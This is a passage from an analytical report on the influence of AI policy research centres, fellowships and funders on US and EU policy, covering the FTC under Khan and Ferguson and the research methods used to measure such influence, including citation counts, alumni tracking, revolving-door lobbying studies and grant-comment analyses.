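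Khan answered the legal objection better than the political one. Her experts could not decide policy, but advisers who write memos and question engineers can still influence decisions. The conflict-of-interest rules she described cover money, including the finances of an expert's employer, but they don't stop researchers from working on a policy their own institute has campaigned for. Congress's rules for outside fellows have a similar gap.

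It would be hard to close without excluding most experts, since anyone who has studied facial recognition for years probably has a view on it. The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group whose former head became Khan's chief of staff, told Fox it was glad the FTC was hiring such people and "not former Amazon and Meta lobbyists". That is a fair point about money, but a company under investigation might still reasonably ask whether advisers who wanted its industry broken up could weigh the evidence fairly.

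### After January 2025

President Trump replaced Khan with Andrew Ferguson, a Republican already on the commission, on 20 January 2025. That July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review investigations and orders from the Biden years that might burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the commission cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson had voted against that order. The agency also removed several posts about AI that staff had published under Khan.

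An order such as Ring's or Rite Aid's stays in force when the chair changes. Cancelling one takes a formal decision, like the commission's on Rytr, but the chair can have a policy post taken off the website at any time. The work most clearly connected with the advisers was therefore the easiest to undo, because their names had appeared in posts and a report.

Khan had also given the agency its own technical staff. The FTC set up an Office of Technology in 2023 to support investigations and advise commissioners, which made it less dependent on borrowed researchers. The office's staff had worked on the cloud inquiry.

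Under Ferguson, the FTC kept pursuing some subjects that interested AI Now. It continued a broad competition investigation of Microsoft, begun under Khan, that included the company's cloud and AI businesses. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children who use them. It issued the orders under the same legal power to demand information that Khan had used for the AI partnerships.

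## How far influence can be measured

Outsiders can find the names of AI Now's staff in an FTC report and a few website posts, but no record shows what the FTC would have done without them. Economists and political scientists have several ways to estimate this counterfactual, but the best ones need records that AI policy centres and their funders mostly keep private.

### Counts of meetings and citations

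The easiest measure to produce is a count of activity, such as the 600 "engagements with decision-makers" that CSET reported for 2023. Such a count shows that a centre is active and that decision-makers are willing to engage with it, but it gives equal weight to a briefing that changed a senator's mind and one that had no effect.

Counts kept by governments are more informative because they also show who else got a meeting. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), one expert pointed to the European Commission's register of senior members' meetings. In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI were with the AI industry. Yet the EU adopted duties for general-purpose models in the AI Act the next year, even though companies had fought against them.

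A citation in an official document is better evidence, since someone in government must at least have known of the work. CSET reported among its 2023 highlights that the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the president, cited CSET's research heavily and featured its recommendations on immigration. But the committee, like CSET, could only make recommendations.

Officials also cite work without acting on it. American agencies must consider the public's written comments before they finish a rule, and a court can strike the rule down if they don't. Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

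Citations also follow political sympathy. Tran and colleagues mention research on congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two parties, which found that only 5% of the cited scientific papers were cited by both sides. A committee that cites a friendly think tank may have agreed with it before reading its report.

Tran and colleagues gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related federal requests for views, and used language models to extract the sources that commenters cited. University comments cited 2.4 times as many sources as company comments of the same length, and about eight times as many research articles. This counts against the theory that companies swamp regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments, though companies can still use lobbying, the press and congressional testimony.

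More than half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them made 55% of these self-citations. Nine of the 38 were universities and 13 were civil society groups. A centre that searched these files for its own name might therefore find mostly its own submissions. The data don't cover what the agencies did with the submissions.

### The fellows who missed out

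Alumni tracking records where people went after a programme. About 60% of people who complete GovAI's three-month fellowship have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. This figure reflects the people GovAI picked as well as what the fellowship did for them. In 2025 GovAI accepted about 81 of 18,000 applicants, and people who get through that kind of selection would often do well anyway.

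The fairest comparison is with finalists whom GovAI narrowly turned down. GovAI hasn't published what became of them, so the two rates below are assumptions, chosen to show how much the result depends on them. The calculation also assumes that the 60% rate from earlier groups will hold for the 81 fellows of 2025.

| Rejected finalists with such a job after a year (assumed) | Gap from GovAI's 60% | Extra people in the field |
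|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 percentage points | 0.40 × 81 ≈ 32 |
| 50% | 10 percentage points | 0.10 × 81 ≈ 8 |

The fellowship looks four times as effective under the first assumption, but both are believable. The low rate would make sense if newcomers had few other ways into the field, and the high rate if most rejected finalists joined Horizon or a similar scheme and ended up in the same offices.

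The measured gap between fellows and rejected finalists may also depend on when they are compared. In GovAI's own survey, the average former fellow thought the programme had brought their career forward by a year. If so, many rejected finalists may be only a year behind, and a comparison after three years would show a much smaller gap than one after a year.

GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of its alumni's careers, which it plans to use to improve selection and career support. Adding the rejected finalists would take fairly little work. But with a single year of data, covering 81 fellows and 81 finalists, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 15 percentage points either way, so a true effect of 10 points could easily go undetected. For an 80% chance of detecting it, GovAI would need roughly 385 people in each group, or nearly five years of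 fellows at the 2025 rate.

The 60% figure also leaves out former fellows who went into AI safety work more broadly, and it counts every post as a gain. If a fellow gets a post at the AI Security Institute that another good candidate would have filled, the government gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. That difference might be large in a small team, but an alumni database can't show it.

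### Asking the people involved

Unlike counts, interviews can show how advice reached the people making a decision. Much of what is known about the 2022 chip controls comes from what officials told The Wire China. But participants tend to remember their own side's contribution best, and few can say what they would have thought without a briefing they attended years earlier.

Some surveys avoid this problem by asking about habits instead of particular decisions. In one that Tran and colleagues describe, 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued public comments that contained data and technical recommendations. This is encouraging for policy centres, which supply both, though former regulators would be expected to give that answer.

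Wei and colleagues carried out 17 interviews with experts about industry influence on AI policy in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked at universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. One was a congressional staffer and another was a former staffer, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a table of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. The study is now mostly of historical interest, because at the time no government was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the US, the UK or the EU.

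In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, or steering officials towards the problems and solutions a company prefers. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners, came up in 13, and the influence companies gain over academics by funding their research came up in ten. Most of the experts still thought that industry had not captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about big companies using strict rules to shut out small ones, which only three interviewees discussed.

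A former congressional staffer told Wei that technical staff sometimes make an office less likely to back "the most extreme" forms of regulation. If so, some of Horizon's fellows may have moderated the AI bills they worked on, contrary to their critics' accusations.

The interview totals count the people who thought a channel was important; they don't measure how much policy changed because of it. Showing interviewees a list probably prompted some of their answers. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, whose own influence on AI policy was then in dispute. The study covered only companies, and it treated think tanks mainly as bodies that companies might influence. A similar study of foundations and policy centres that interviewed more congressional staff would be valuable, but nobody seems to have done one.

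### Drafts and final texts

Comparing drafts with final texts can date a change to within days, as with the September 2025 amendments to California's SB 53, but it can't always show who wanted the change. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, listed the revisions to their California report without naming who had asked for them.

The method is better at ruling influence out than at proving it. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied public consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the US, and concluded that officials in all three made little use of the responses. Colombia received 73 responses to its draft roadmap for adopting AI, more than half of them from academics. It published the final text six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content. Officials had little time for rewriting, so the academics probably changed very little.

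A match between advice and a final text is hard to interpret. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule can suit a group without the group having captured the regulator. The overlap that Senator Cruz found between Jeff Alstott's testimony and Biden's executive order is ambiguous for the same reason.

### When a senator leaves office

A natural experiment relies on an event that changes one thing for some people and leaves it unchanged for others like them. The best-known example in research on the revolving door is *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012). The paper examines whether clients who hire former congressional staff as lobbyists are paying for their knowledge of how Congress works or for their connections to former bosses. When a former boss leaves the Senate, the lobbyist keeps the knowledge but loses the connection.

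"Revolving Door Lobbyists" matches US lobbying disclosures from 1998 to 2008 with records of who had worked for which politician. It compares each lobbyist's revenue before and after a former boss left office, using as a benchmark lobbyists whose former bosses, in the same party and chamber, stayed. Revenue fell by an average of 24% for the 88 lobbyists whose former bosses left the Senate. For a typical former staffer, that was about $182,000 a year.

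The details make the result hard to explain away:

- Revenue had not been falling beforehand. It dropped in the first six months after the senator left, and was still about 20% lower three years later.
- The loss was 36% if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% for the Appropriations Committee. Lobbyists whose senators had sat on neither showed no measurable loss.
- A departing member of the House made little difference on average, but one from the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee cost a former staffer 35%.

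This is strong evidence that clients pay for access. It doesn't show that they got the laws they wanted, as Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only registered lobbyists, and the law defines a lobbyist as someone who spends at least 20% of their working time on lobbying. A policy researcher who briefs officials for a few hours a month falls well below that threshold. *Shadow Lobbyists* (2023), a later paper by two of the three economists and Rocco d'Este, examines the limits of these disclosure rules.

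Policy centres don't charge by the briefing, so they have no revenue to track in this way, but they have been through a similar shock. Biden's appointees, including several former CSET staff, left the White House in January 2025. Requests from their offices should then have fallen sharply if those offices had consulted CSET mainly because of personal ties, and less if they had wanted the research. CSET could test this with its own calendar, but it would need a comparison with offices where no CSET alumni had worked, because a new president changes the demand for advice everywhere.

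Horizon could run a cleaner test of its influence. Most of its fellows receive several offers and accept one, so each year some offices want a Horizon fellow and don't get one. A researcher could compare the AI bills, amendments and hearing questions from these offices over the following year with those from offices that got fellows. Because both groups wanted a fellow, this would deal with the main objection to such comparisons, that offices with fellows cared more about AI to begin with. The numbers would be small, and fellows may prefer the busiest offices, but this would still be better evidence than anything Politico or Horizon has offered.

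### Grants and what grantees write

Critics of Coefficient Giving say that a single donor's money shapes what many organisations tell the government. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea for large companies. They matched comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with donations by the companies' charitable foundations. In the year after a donation, the recipient was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When the company and the recipient both commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's language.

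Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between corporate donations and nonprofits' comments. In the first, "comments-for-sale", nonprofits change what they write in return for money. One of their examples is a $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation to an association of children's dentists. Around that time, the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". In the second, "comments facilitation", the company funds nonprofits that already agree with it so that their views are heard.

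The same company and nonprofit wrote more similar comments just after a gift than at other times. This slightly favours the explanation that gifts change what nonprofits write, over the explanation that companies give to nonprofits that already agree with them. But even where the nonprofit already agreed, its comment can mislead officials, who may take it as independent support if they don't know about the gift.

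Coefficient Giving has no sales to protect, and many of its grants are public, which removes part of the problem. A researcher could repeat the study for AI by combining its grant announcements with the comments that Tran and colleagues collected. If grantees' comments moved towards the foundation's stated views after a grant, the critics would have a much stronger case. If grantees had held those views all along, the money would mainly have amplified them. That is a different complaint, though it would still matter in a debate with few participants.

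### Looking for capture

Regulatory capture is the most serious charge in these disputes, but some definitions of it are much broader than others. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention. Capture in that sense is very common. Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. But their interviewees named 14 different goals when asked what the public interest in regulating AI was. People who disagree about the goals of regulation will also disagree about whether industry has captured it.

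Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 news articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common types were attempts to control the narrative, such as claims that regulation stifles innovation, and the breaking or contentious reading of existing laws. The study is a useful catalogue of tactics that journalists noticed, but it can't show whether a tactic worked, and it misses any lobbying that stayed out of the press.

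The Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group, has tracked more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials who now work for AI companies. Its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) goes further and describes such hiring as a way for the industry to get its "wish list", including "lax regulations".

The count alone can't support that claim. It would have to be compared with the number of senior officials who left for other industries, and considered alongside what the hired officials did in government. The lobbying research also weakens part of the argument, because these officials' former bosses are out of power, so their contacts should have lost much of their value. Companies may want their expertise, and may also be betting on a future Democratic administration, as the group suspects.

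### Why everyone's claims run high

Centres have to show their funders results, but they tend to hear from people who found their work useful. In CSET's report for 2023, its director, Dewey Murdick, asked readers to keep telling him how its work informed policy, a request that readers who had ignored the work were unlikely to answer. Murdick also wrote that CSET's research on disinformation had given policymakers an "18-month head start" on ChatGPT. The research did come out 18 months earlier, in May 2021, but he gave no example of a policymaker who had used the time.

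Funders help judge whether the grants they chose have worked. A foundation that has given a centre $100 million has an incentive to conclude that the centre made a difference, and so do the staff who recommended the grant.

Critics benefit from making their opponents look powerful. Politico's 2023 investigation had a headline about advisers who "took over Washington", but the article counted "more than a dozen" fellows. The Washington Examiner said in a 2026 headline that a nonprofit had "shaped" Biden's AI policy, but accepted in the article that ties to CSET didn't mean its donors were dictating anyone's opinions. Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some accusations of capture because they came from businesses that stood to gain from them.

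A centre and its harshest critics can both have reason to exaggerate its influence, so their agreement that it has great influence is weak evidence. A centre under attack has good reason to admit as little as possible. When Politico asked about Biden's executive order, RAND's spokesperson mentioned only initial recommendations, which makes that answer useful as a minimum estimate of RAND's influence.

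### Records that would settle more

Much of the missing evidence probably exists already in somebody's files. These records would help most:

- **Fellowships:** what happened to rejected finalists, and which offices made offers that fellows declined. A programme could also fill its last few places by lottery among finalists it can't confidently rank, which would give it a fair comparison group.
- **Centres:** the date, recipient and subject of each briefing, published after a year or two.
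- **Governments:** any text that outsiders supplied for a rule or an executive order, with the date it arrived.
- **Funders:** the date, size and purpose of every grant, including money that passes through donor-advised funds.

An official who knows that a briefing will appear in a public log may ask safer questions, or ask a company's lobbyist instead. Publishing the log after a delay would help, as would naming the office but not the person.

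Even complete records would leave some disputes open. A fellowship programme runs every year, so its results may reveal a pattern over time, but the October 2022 chip rule happened once. Good archives might show which official wrote which paragraph and what research that person had read, but not whether the White House, which wanted the controls anyway, would have found someone else to write them.
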